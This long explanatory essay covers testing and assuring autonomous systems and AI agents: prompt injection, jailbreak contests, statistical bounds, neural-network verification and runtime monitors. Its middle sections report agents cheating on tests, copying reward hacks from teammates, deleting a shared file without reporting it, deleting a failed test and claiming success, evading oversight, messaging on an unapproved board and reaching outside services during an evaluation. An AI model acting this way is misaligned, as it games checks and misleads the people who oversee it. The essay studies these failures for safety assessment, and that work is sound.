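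Most of those would be gibberish, and most sensible emails differ in ways that should not matter. But testers have no written rule for which differences do matter. They could build a covering array from factors such as the sender, the topic and the type of attachment, yet two emails with the same values might differ in one sentence that changes what the agent does. The model also reads the manager's instructions, a supplier's email and its own notes as one continuous text, much as a single network may combine data from all of a car's sensors. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, noted in 2025 that designing such test scenarios involves "an enormous number of degrees of freedom" and that no single team could explore them all.

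### Inputs that an attacker chooses

Anyone can email the wholesaler, so an outsider might send a message telling the agent to replace a supplier's bank details with the outsider's own, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. Suppose the company tests the agent on 2,995 emails drawn at random from its archive, and the agent handles them all correctly. By the zero-failure bound, its error rate on ordinary emails is probably below one in 1,000. The test provides no evidence about how the agent handles emails written to make it fail, since the archive may not contain any. Delivery robots face this problem less often, because pedestrians do not usually look for weaknesses in a robot's software to exploit.

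Testers recruit attackers to find inputs that make models misbehave. Gray Swan, a security company, held a public contest with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. Participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, and about 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded (Gray Swan, 2025). In a November 2026 contest, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for the most resistant of 24 models to 11.4% for the least resistant, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

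A failure rate of 0.3% is more worrying when attackers can keep trying. At that rate, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers refine the ones that nearly worked. Once they find wording that works, they can send it to other companies that use the same model. An average over all attempts, including the clumsy ones, is therefore a poor guide to what a skilled attacker could do. The wholesaler could limit the damage by restricting the agent's permissions, but it could not judge from a sample of ordinary emails how urgently it needs to do so.

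### How errors build up over a task

Suppose the agent takes each step correctly with probability r, its errors are independent, and any error spoils the task. It then completes T steps with probability

r^T.

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it has a 90% chance of completing ten steps without an error, a 37% chance for 100 steps and a 0.004% chance for 1,000. To complete 100 steps without an error nine times out of ten, it could make only about one error in 950 steps.

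If an agent repairs nine in ten of its errors before they do any harm, its effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. The simple formula therefore underestimates the success rate for much programming work, where an agent can run its code, see it fail and try again. The formula is more realistic for actions that can't be reversed, such as a payment that the agent may not be able to recover.

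Correlated errors can make an agent fail the same tasks every time, which a tester cannot detect by running each task once. For example, two agents might each complete 37% of 100-step tasks. The first makes independent errors and has a 37% chance of completing each task. The second always fails the 63% of tasks it misunderstands and always completes the rest. Running each task five times would clearly distinguish the two agents.

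| Agent | Tasks completed at least once in five runs | Tasks completed in all five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 90% | 0.7% |
| Errors that depend on the task | 37% | 37% |

The second agent is more useful to a company that can find out which tasks it handles, because the first needs somebody to check every result and rerun the failed tasks.

Errors can also be correlated within a run, because an agent reads its context at each step and text that enters the context usually stays there. Vaid (2026) measured this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using agents that could cheat on programming problems by writing code to satisfy a faulty test. After seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted during a first problem, 70% of agents cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no teammate's work.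 When a fresh agent with only the first agent's notes took on the second problem, the figures were 39% and 32%. A tester who starts every task in a new conversation would miss most of the effect.

### When an agent can pass by cheating

Testers often use an automatic oracle to decide whether an agent has passed a test. In many cybersecurity tests, an agent passes if it submits a secret string, called a flag, that it should be able to obtain only by breaking into a simulated system. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 tasks and audited the record of every run. Under ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as finding a published solution online or reading the flag in the test software's own files. Without the passes that involved cheating, the success rate was 26.1%.

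In these tests, web access added an input channel that changed what the tests measured. NIST calls it solution contamination when an agent solves a task with information that would not be available in the situation the test imitates. Testers can block web access, but they are then testing the agent without an input channel it may have when deployed.

Kouremetis also varied the instructions while keeping the tasks the same. The strictest version listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, and the remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test software. In four models, cheating increased under stricter instructions, but some of those increases could be due to chance because there were only 23 runs for each model and set of instructions.

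AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability tests. The five models tried to cheat in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs on cybersecurity tasks, according to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study. The institute uses "cheating" for any breach of a task's limits or rules and does not infer a humanlike intention to deceive. Models did not always admit cheating when asked, and neither their reviews of their own work nor their written reasoning revealed every case. AISI therefore has people check the runs behind its published results, which makes each test more expensive.

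Written reasoning is still valuable to testers, who have no comparable record for most neural networks, but it may become less valuable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people monitor agents are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

In one of AISI's runs, autonomy also took the test beyond its planned limits. A configuration error had made the task impossible, but the model kept trying. It wrote and ran code that contacted internet services outside the institute's systems, and this set off a security alarm. A person approving each step could have stopped the run much earlier.

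### Other agents as an input channel

Vaid's experiments varied what an agent learns from its teammates while keeping the task fixed. In every problem, one of the visible tests had a wrong expected answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade code written specially for the test inputs and told agents to report any task they could not complete. Most experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone.

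One experiment varied only the number of accepted cheats in a file of teammates' earlier work. The table gives the percentage of agents that cheated.

| Model | No cheats in the file | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44 | 96 | 100 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17 | 58 | 68 |
| gpt-4.1 | 9 | 86 | 94 |

The first cheat had by far the largest effect. Models also differed greatly. In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time.

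The 44% in the first row is far above the 7% for agents working alone, probably because of a single sentence telling agents that the system would label code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Lone agents that received this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases. Agents in a team cheated in only 4 of 68 when the sentence was missing and the file was empty. A tester might easily have left this sentence off the list of factors to vary.

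The number of teammates affected cheating much less than what those teammates had written in the file. When the file was empty, none of 155 agents in teams of seven cheated, and only two of 159 did in teams of 256. Counting input channels would therefore have predicted the risk of cheating poorly in these experiments.

The effect of a warning also depended on how the file labelled teammates' code. When the code was unlabelled, a warning from an honest agent reduced cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18, but 82% of agents cheated despite a warning when the file labelled the cheat as accepted. Testing warnings only on unlabelled code would greatly overstate how well they work once the system has accepted a cheat.

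Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the unlabelled code that six neighbours had written in the previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the next round to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Copying may not explain all of that difference. In a separate experiment, seeing six teammates' honest code fail raised the rate of cheating from 0% to 14%. But the experiments that changed only the contents of the file show that a visible cheat has a large effect by itself. The networks used one model and one kind of programming task, so 44% is not a general rate of contagion. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

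Vaid planted the first cheat in most of these experiments, but The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes an agent that found one by itself. The agents were trying to prove mathematical conjectures in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. One agent discovered that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem, which made the statement trivially true without changing its text. A shared library automatically stored every accepted proof, and other agents found the false proofs there while looking for useful techniques. The group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

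Testers may not even know which communication channels exist. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) recounts how, in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to stay isolated during a cybersecurity test exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that the messages may have had less influence than they seem to, because agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid's networks avoid this problem because the agents did not choose whose code they saw.

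### What 25 scenarios can establish

In December 2026, Gray Swan published results for 20 models on a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and the company runs each variant five times. In one case that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished the task without reporting the deletion.

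OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the test is much less reliable for ranking models with similar scores. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, about as wide as it would be with 140 independent runs.

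The averages also don't show how consistent each model is. A model would score 0.8% if it cheated in one run out of five in a single scenario and never in the other 24. A score of 4% could come from a model that always cheats in one scenario, or from one that cheats occasionally in all of them. If the model cheats in only one scenario, a user could avoid the problem by not giving it that kind of task. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, which can help users tell these cases apart.

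Repeating a scenario improves the estimate for that scenario but does not test the model in a new situation. Suppose a model faced 25 situations chosen at random from those it would meet in use and never cheated. By the zero-failure bound, it could still cheat in up to 11% of all such situations. Gray Swan's researchers wrote their scenarios themselves, so even this weak limit does not apply to the model's behavior in use. The company keeps the scenarios private so that they stay out of training data, but this makes it harder for a business to judge how closely they resemble its own work.

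Results for one hazard may not predict results for another. Google's newest Gemini models cheated more often than the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models but were among the most resistant to indirect prompt injection. Rates for the same hazard also vary between studies. Kouremetis measured cheating at 33.0% under ordinary instructions and cites an earlier NIST audit that found it in 0.3% of the records from a cybersecurity test. Differences in tasks, models and audit thoroughness could all contribute to this gap.

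### When a model recognises a test

Testers can infer how a system will behave in use only if it would behave the same way in the same situation during a test. An anti-lock brake cannot distinguish a test bench from a road, but a language model may notice clues, such as an invented company or a password left in an improbably convenient place, and consider that it might be in a test.

A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as it otherwise would, but testers have to show that it does. Suppose a model completes 1,000 test runs without misbehaving, and in 960 of them its reasoning mentions that it may be in a test. The zero-failure bound limits the rate of misbehaviour to about 0.3% if suspicion makes no difference. If it might, only the other 40 runs are evidence about how the model behaves when it takes its work to be real, and they limit the rate to only about 7%. Even some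 of those 40 may involve suspicions that the model did not write down. More runs of the same kind would lower this limit slowly, because only one in 25 would be informative.

Researchers can compare how a model behaves when it suspects it is being tested with how it behaves when it does not. *cs2881r week 8 when agents prefer hacking to failure* describes experiments with four models on a sorting task, in 24 scenarios that varied the threats, the difficulty and the instructions. The experimenters compared how often Claude Opus 4 cheated when it stated that it was in a test with how often it cheated when it stated that it was in real use. The check is useful, but the model's beliefs are not assigned at random. A scenario that looks artificial may also make cheating unusually easy.

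Mistaking real work for an exercise can be dangerous, because an agent might then take risks that it would otherwise avoid. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that an agent took real actions on the internet during one of AISI's tests, and that the institute was unsure when the agent had understood that they were real and how far it had believed it was in a fictional scenario.

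Records of ordinary use avoid the artificial settings that let agents recognize a test. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of overstated success and of evading oversight, each in about 2% of sessions. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the set. At these rates, a programmer who starts 50 sessions a week would encounter about one severe case of each kind per week.

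## Limiting what must be tested: proof, restricted use and runtime assurance

A test shows what a system does with one input or one sequence of inputs. Formal verification uses mathematics to show what the system does with every input in a region, including untested ones.

Suppose a tiny neural network sets the delivery robot's speed from two readings: the distance to the nearest obstacle, x, and the light level, y. Each reading runs from 0 to 1. The network has two neurons, a and b:

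a = max(0, x + y)

b = max(0, x − y)

speed = a − b.

The speed is in metres per second, and a negative speed means the robot reverses. Each neuron passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, a rule known as ReLU. The robot has no rear sensor, so its makers require that it never reverse faster than 0.5 metres per second.

The simplest method, interval bounds, calculates each neuron's range from the ranges of its inputs. The sum x + y lies between 0 and 2, and so does a. The difference x − y lies between −1 and 1, so b lies between 0 and 1. The speed is therefore at least 0 − 1 = −1. This bound is too low to prove the requirement, but the robot may still meet it. The two extremes cannot occur together, because a is 0 only when both readings are 0 and b is 1 only when x is 1, but interval bounds do not take such connections between neurons into account.

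Splitting the region tightens the bounds. If x is between 0 and 0.5, then b is at most 0.5 and the speed is at least −0.5. If x is between 0.5 and 1, then a is at least 0.5 and b is at most 1, so the speed is again at least −0.5. Together, these two calculations prove the requirement for all of the infinitely many values of x between 0 and 1.

Splitting on a neuron works even better here. If x is less than y, then b is 0 and the speed is x + y. Otherwise b is x − y, and the speed is (x + y) − (x − y) = 2y. Neither speed can be negative, so the robot never reverses. The leading verification programs combine these ideas by tracking how each neuron depends on the inputs and splitting the problem where the bounds are too loose to settle it.

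### From five inputs to an image

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. One version uses 45 small neural networks, each with 300 neurons. Each network has five inputs, which describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft, and five outputs, which score the possible advice, such as a left turn. The designers kept the inputs down to five by training a separate network for each combination of two further quantities, the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation.

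Researchers have written ten properties that these networks should satisfy. One is that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Each property covers whole ranges of distance, angle and speed. Testing 100 values of each input would take ten billion tests per network and could still miss a fault between those values.

Checking the properties on the networks they apply to requires 186 queries. In the original work, these took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three programs have now settled all 186, within a limit of about two minutes per query. They proved that the property held in 139 queries and found counterexamples in the other 47, which give engineers exact inputs to examine.

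A small number of inputs helps because of geometry. Each neuron in a network's first layer draws a flat boundary through the space of inputs, with the neuron active on one side and inactive on the other. Between the boundaries, the layer follows one simple linear formula. With n neurons and k inputs, the number of such regions is at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, k).

Fifty neurons can divide the input space into at most 1,276 regions with two inputs, about 2.4 million with five, and 2^50, or about 1.1 quadrillion, with 50 or more. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* (Ferlez and Shoukry, 2020) used this limit on the number of regions to show that, for two types of network, verification time grows only polynomially with the number of neurons if everything else stays fixed.

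A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels gives a network 3,072 inputs. Verifiers cannot cover all possible photographs, so they usually start from one photograph and check whether the network's answer stays the same when every pixel changes slightly. The table gives the result of the program that settled the most queries in each of six sets from the 2026 competition.

| Networks | Region that each query covers | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled |
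|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Wide ranges of five inputs | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Simple control tasks | All states within set limits, two to six variables | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Photographs, 200 categories | Small changes to one image | 139 | 39 | 22 |
| Photographs, 100 categories | Small changes to one image | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Photographs, including cases chosen as hard | Small changes to one image | 27 | 11 | 22 |
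| Traffic signs | Small changes to one image | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The unsettled photographs make verification look weaker than it is, because the team that proposed the 200-category and 100-category sets left out images that a simpler method could already verify. In the larger trial on which the fifth set is based, the winning program settled 95% of 60,000 queries, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. Network size also matters less than it did. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) described methods as limited either by the number of neurons or by the number of inputs that could vary. In 2026, the winner proved all 18 queries about a network with 138 million weights, including queries that let all 150,528 input values vary.

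These proofs are narrow, however. One network in the larger trial classifies 83.5% of test photographs correctly, but the verifier could prove for only 66.0% that the answer stays correct when each pixel changes by up to 2/255 of the brightness range. For a similar network trained for changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Developers had trained both networks in a way that makes proofs easier but lowers accuracy. Ordinary networks classify well over 95% of these photographs correctly.

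Even the larger of those changes is smaller than darkening an image by 5% of the brightness range, which changes each pixel by about 13/255 and so falls outside the proved region. A proof of this kind might therefore not have covered the darker road image on which the steering network turned into the guard rail, and it would not have covered a different photograph of the same road. Nobody has a formula for whether an image contains a pedestrian, so the verifier has to start from images that people have already labelled.

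The ACAS Xu proofs cover one decision at a time and assume that the five readings are correct, so they don't prove that two aircraft will stay apart. The control tasks in the table come closer to that kind of proof because each query includes a model of how the system moves, but they have at most six variables. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) considers formal methods impractical for complex spacecraft control because they still work only for small state spaces and short periods.

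A verifier can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 verifiers in the competition gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, although the winner did so only once. The organisers want each verifier to eventually produce a proof that a separate program can check. Computers also round their calculations, so a network in use may behave slightly differently from the exact mathematical version in a proof.

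### How hard verification is in theory

In 2017, Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a given property is NP-complete. Running the network on a proposed counterexample quickly confirms or rejects it, but no known method quickly decides, for every network, whether a counterexample exists. Such a method would also solve thousands of other hard problems. The complementary problem, proving that there is no counterexample, is coNP-hard. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that it remains so even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

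These results concern the worst case and do not predict how long it will take to verify a particular network. For example, one competition set consists of networks that encode 3-SAT, a standard hard problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. The set has 100 problems with up to 100 variables each, which allow up to about 10^30 combinations of values, yet four of the competing programs solved them all.

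Some stronger claims depended on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that every method of solving 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) considers a network with ℓ layers and d inputs, whose description has length N. A known algorithm can check it in a time that grows roughly as

N^((ℓ − 1)d).

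With one hidden layer, ℓ is 2, so the exponent is about 5 for five inputs and about 3,072 for the small photograph. The paper also showed that, if the hypothesis is true, no algorithm can greatly improve on this when the numbers of layers and inputs grow together.

OpenAI announced a refutation of the hypothesis on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave another. The lower bound is therefore no longer supported, and a much faster algorithm might exist. The known algorithm still works, and the NP-completeness result still holds because it did not depend on the hypothesis. It remains unknown whether P equals NP, in which case every NP-complete problem would have an efficient solution.

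The refutation does not speed up verification in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every problem with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store a problem that large.

### Restricting where a system works and what it may do

When developers cannot prove that a system is safe everywhere, they can narrow its operational design domain. Suppose the delivery robot's makers let it operate only at the two brightest of its five light levels and the middle three of its five battery temperatures. The number of input combinations for one decision falls from 15,625 to 3,750. For three decisions, it falls by a factor of about 72, from 3.8 trillion to about 53 billion.

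The robot also becomes less useful. In December it would miss every delivery after dark, when customers may want them most. Waymo's service similarly became less useful in 2026, when the company stopped freeway trips and suspended service in several cities during extreme weather.

Developers can also restrict what a system may do. Suppose the wholesaler's agent can propose a change to a supplier's bank details but cannot make it. Then none of the 10^500 possible emails can cause the agent to redirect a payment by itself. The tester has to check that the restriction works, which is a much smaller job than checking the agent's response to every email. But an employee has to review each proposed change, and the protection disappears if the employee approves changes without reading them.

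A restricted system must also detect when it has left its domain. In an earlier example, a tenth of the robot's trips were icy and it collided on one icy trip in 100, or one trip in 1,000 overall. Suppose its makers ban icy trips and add a detector that recognises ice 95% of the time but also raises a false alarm on 2% of other trips. The robot now makes only 0.5% of its trips on ice, and its collision rate falls to one in 20,000. It also refuses 11.3% of all trips, including 1.8% that were not icy. By the zero-failure bound, the makers need 59 icy trials without a miss to support the 95% figure.

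Such a detector recognises only the departures that its designers described. Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024), in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, call for methods that distinguish a system that has left its operating limits from one whose model describes those limits wrongly. They also point out that detecting a problem does not determine how to respond. A monitor may detect that a car's brakes have weakened, but somebody must still decide whether the car should brake earlier, stop or keep to less hazardous conditions. The Waymo that drove into floodwater in San Antonio had detected the water but responded wrongly.

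### How runtime assurance works

Runtime assurance connects detection to a response that engineers have verified in advance. In the classic design, known as Simplex, it repeats four steps many times a second:

1. A complex controller, which may be a neural network, proposes an action.
2. A simpler monitor predicts whether the system could still reach safety after that action.
3. A switching rule lets the action through if the answer is yes, and otherwise transfers control.
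4. A simple fallback controller keeps the system safe or brings it to a safe state.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the fallback does not have to do the same job as the complex controller. For example, a delivery robot's fallback could stop the robot to avoid hitting someone, even though the parcel would not be delivered.

Suppose a monitor must keep the delivery robot from running into stationary obstacles. It needs only the robot's speed, v, and the distance to the obstacle. It applies the brakes when that distance is no greater than

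vt + v²/(2b).

Here t is the longest delay before the brakes act, including the time until the monitor's next check, and b is the deceleration they can provide. If t is 0.3 seconds and b is 2 metres per second squared, a robot travelling at 2 metres per second needs 0.6 + 1.0 = 1.6 metres to stop. At half that speed, it needs 0.55 metres. A more careful rule would also allow for any acceleration during the delay.

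The rule covers sequences of any length. If the robot can stop in time now, the monitor lets it drive until the next check only if it will still be able to stop in time then. The same reasoning applies at every later check, so the rule holds for all 3.8 trillion input histories, and it would still hold if a much larger network drove the robot. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, express the same idea for automatic emergency braking, where braking from any state in a set of known safe states must lead to another state in that set.

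Testers still have to check the assumptions by measuring the braking, the delay and the accuracy of the sensors in every condition the robot may meet. If wet leaves halve the deceleration, the robot needs 2.6 metres to stop. If the monitor triggers braking only at 1.6 metres, the robot would hit the obstacle at about 1.4 metres per second. The makers could set the monitor for wet leaves all the time, but the robot would then brake early on dry days and might make little progress on a crowded pavement.

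The complex controller must also be unable to alter or bypass the monitor. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends isolating critical code from the rest of the software.

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish switching, in which the fallback takes over completely, from filtering, which changes the proposed action only as much as safety requires. Filtering can enforce several limits at once and interferes less, but it needs access to the system's low-level controls. A supplier who can only choose a vehicle's next waypoint may have to use a more cautious method.

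### Trials in an aircraft and a satellite

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports September 2024 tests of a system of this kind on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter that an AI can fly. In these tests, a human pilot flew the aircraft and deliberately tried to break the safety limits. The pilot was a reasonable substitute for an unreliable AI because the method does not depend on where the commands come from.

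The fallback was a level 180-degree turn. The system repeatedly predicted what would happen if the aircraft began that turn immediately, and calculated the smallest safety margin, h, along the way. It then mixed the two sets of commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback's command, where λ = e^(−βh).

Far from any limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot has control. At the limit, h is 0 and λ is 1, so the fallback has control. The constant β determines how early the fallback begins to intervene.

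The system completed all 14 tests over five flights. It kept the aircraft between its altitude limits of 18,700 and 22,700 feet and prevented it from crossing a virtual boundary in the airspace. However, the force on the pilot briefly exceeded the 4 g limit by a fraction of a g. The system capped the commanded force at 4 g, but the aircraft overshot the command. The system's simplified model, which treats the aircraft as a single point and ignores wind, did not predict this overshoot.

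By the zero-failure bound, 14 successes in comparable tests show only that the failure rate is probably below 19%. Most of the confidence therefore has to come from the mathematical proof and the accuracy of the model. The proof applies to the model and not directly to the aircraft, as the overshoot illustrates.

Hobbs and colleagues tested a different kind of monitor on a small satellite. A neural network had to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of a target direction and at least 45 degrees away from the Sun. When the Sun approached the target direction, the network turned the sensor away to keep the required distance from the Sun, but the sensor missed the pointing requirement from about 1,250 seconds into the test.

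A statistical watchdog, which predicts performance from the activity of the network's neurons, would have given a warning. On the flight data, its forecast began to fall at about 900 seconds, nearly six minutes before the network missed the requirement. The watchdog also measures how unfamiliar the conditions are, and that measure stayed low, so a monitor that looked only for departures from the training conditions would have missed the problem. One flight cannot establish how often the watchdog would raise false alarms. Hobbs and colleagues leave results for the part of their system that takes control to a later paper, so this trial is evidence only about prediction.

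The flight followed thousands of simulations, ten tests with the satellite's processor and eight with more of its hardware. The processor tests exposed an error in calculating the steering commands. A monitor therefore did not replace ordinary testing in this project.

### Where runtime assurance falls short

A working monitor and fallback would remove the need to test the complex controller for safety only if the monitor always received correct information, the fallback could always reach a safe state, and control could pass between the complex controller and the fallback without causing problems.

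The monitor may depend on the same faulty perception as the controller. If the robot's camera network misses a pedestrian, a monitor that gets its distances from that network will not brake either. Engineers can give the monitor its own sensor, such as a radar that measures distance without identifying objects. Suppose the camera network misses one obstacle in 1,000 and the radar misses one in 100. If the misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle once in 100,000 encounters. Supporting that figure directly would take about 300,000 encounters without a joint miss. Supporting the two separate figures takes only 2,995 encounters without a camera miss and 299 without a radar miss, though the overall confidence is somewhat lower.

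The weak point is again the assumption that the misses are independent. A correlation of just 0.1 between them would raise the rate of joint failures to about one in 3,000. Simple sensors also raise false alarms, which is why Tesla's designers had Autopilot ignore stationary objects on radar. A monitor that braked for every radar return might be safe in theory, but owners might find it so annoying that they turned it off.

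Some systems have no safe state. A pavement robot can usually stop, but an aircraft cannot stop in the air, and a car that stops in a fast lane may cause a crash. Handing control to a person often does not solve the problem. Rueß and Burton note that emergency braking has to act faster than a human can react, and that a human fallback becomes less available as autonomy increases.

The usual reply is that the fallback only has to keep the system safe until a better option appears. The F-16's level turn does this as long as the aircraft has fuel and clear airspace. Engineers can also stop a system from entering places where its fallback would not work. For example, the monitor could keep the robot off a railway crossing unless it has time to cross. This makes the system safer by shrinking its domain, but also makes it less useful, as any other restriction would.

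Switching can create new hazards. A robot that brakes at 1.59 metres and drives on at 1.61 may lurch back and forth. Alternating between two controllers can make a system unstable even if each is stable by itself. Singletary and colleagues saw a mild version of this when their pilot kept pushing towards an altitude limit and the aircraft bounced gently up and down. They could have reduced the bouncing by giving the fallback more control near the limit, but they chose to leave the pilot more authority.

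One remedy is to set a stricter condition for returning control than for taking it away. The robot could start braking at 1.6 metres but resume only when it has 2.5 metres of clear pavement. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes an experiment that used a similar rule. After a push disturbed a machine controlled by a neural network, the monitor switched to the safe controller and reactivated the network only once the machine was well within its safe range. The stricter condition keeps the machine under its less capable controller for longer. Testers also have to test the handovers, because the fallback may leave the machine in a state the neural network has never encountered.

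A monitor also protects only against the dangers its designers built it to detect. The robot's braking rule would not stop it from blocking a wheelchair user's path. A distance monitor on a Waymo would not have stopped it from passing a school bus, because the road ahead was clear. A monitor that prevented this would have to recognise school buses, flashing lights and stop arms, so it would probably need another learned component with its own large behaviour space. This monitor would still be easier to test than the whole driving system, because testers would only have to decide whether the car should have waited.

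## How practitioners and regulators combine the evidence

A developer who has track tests, a proof, simulations and on-road records must still show that together they justify letting a system operate. Developers usually do this with an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) describes its parts as a top claim, sub-claims that together imply it, evidence for each sub-claim, and the assumptions under which the reasoning holds.

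Suppose the makers of the delivery robot, which has a radar and a braking monitor, want to make a claim about people standing in its path.

| Part of the argument | Statement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | In daylight, the robot runs into a standing person on fewer than one trip in 1,000 | The two sub-claims |
| Braking sub-claim | If the radar reports a person at least 1.6 metres ahead, the robot stops in time | Proof of the braking rule; track tests of the brakes |
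| Detection sub-claim | The radar fails to report a standing person by that distance on fewer than one trip in 1,000 | 299 track encounters without a miss; simulations; records of 1,000 supervised trips |

The proof assumes a certain deceleration and delay, which engineers have to measure. For detection, the zero-failure bound limits the miss rate to one in 100 with 95% confidence if the radar misses none of 299 track encounters. The field records show how often such encounters happen. If there were 80 in 1,000 trips, the average is below one in ten trips, also with 95% confidence. Multiplying the two limits gives at most one miss per 1,000 trips. Each limit has a 5% risk of error, so the makers can have at least 90% confidence in the detection sub-claim if the track encounters are representative. Engineers also use simulation to look for postures and angles that the radar might miss, which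 they then try on the track, but its results don't enter this calculation.

Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are doubts that would break a step in the argument if true. A reviewer might point out that the engineers measured the brakes only on clean pavement. On wet leaves the robot needs 2.6 metres to stop, so the braking sub-claim fails, although the proof contains no mistake. The makers could set the robot to brake at 2.6 metres, but the radar would then have to report people at that distance, and the track encounters covered only 1.6 metres. Changing the braking rule would therefore remove part of the evidence for detection, which is easy to overlook when separate teams keep the brake and radar results.

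Suppliers can write parts of the argument. Adler and Klaes give the example of an infrared camera that detects workers if their clothes do not hide their body heat. The supplier can claim only that the camera works under this assumption. The company that uses it must then restrict what workers wear or add another sensor.

### What testers report

Song, Engström and Runeson (2021), of Lund University, compared research with industrial practice in *Concepts in Testing of Autonomous Systems*. They reviewed 45 papers, held a focus group in April 2020 with eight people from a network of testers in southern Sweden, and interviewed five people who had worked with autonomous systems in the automotive, mobility and manufacturing industries. They sorted their findings into themes, then merged the themes into one account.

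They identified four main obstacles: unpredictable environments, complex systems and scenarios, poor access to data, and a lack of testing standards. Conventional testing, which moves from units of code to components, whole systems, test tracks and roads, still took up most of the effort, although many researchers considered it inadequate. Most of the newer methods in the study came from the papers, because each practitioner usually concentrated on one or two approaches. A software architect in the car industry preferred to put most of the effort into worst-case scenarios, and expected to learn what else needed testing only after testing had begun.

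The practitioners whom Song, Gao and colleagues interviewed for their 2026 study still reported some of the same problems. The two studies covered different people and systems, so they don't measure how much practice improved in between.

Interviews can reveal problems that a calculation would miss. One of the Lund interviewees, for example, struggled to get data that other organisations owned. But 13 people recruited through the researchers' own networks cannot show how common such a problem is. Six of the eight people in the focus group also had research or academic job titles.

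Interviews cannot show that a system is safe. Testers can describe the failures they found, but not the ones everybody missed, and they may be wrong about what their tests prove. For example, no driving distance guarantees a car's safety, but the Lund study reports an argument, shared by its interviewees, that "a number of million kilometers" would do so if driving them were not so expensive. Even Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles without a death would show only that a car is probably no deadlier than human drivers.

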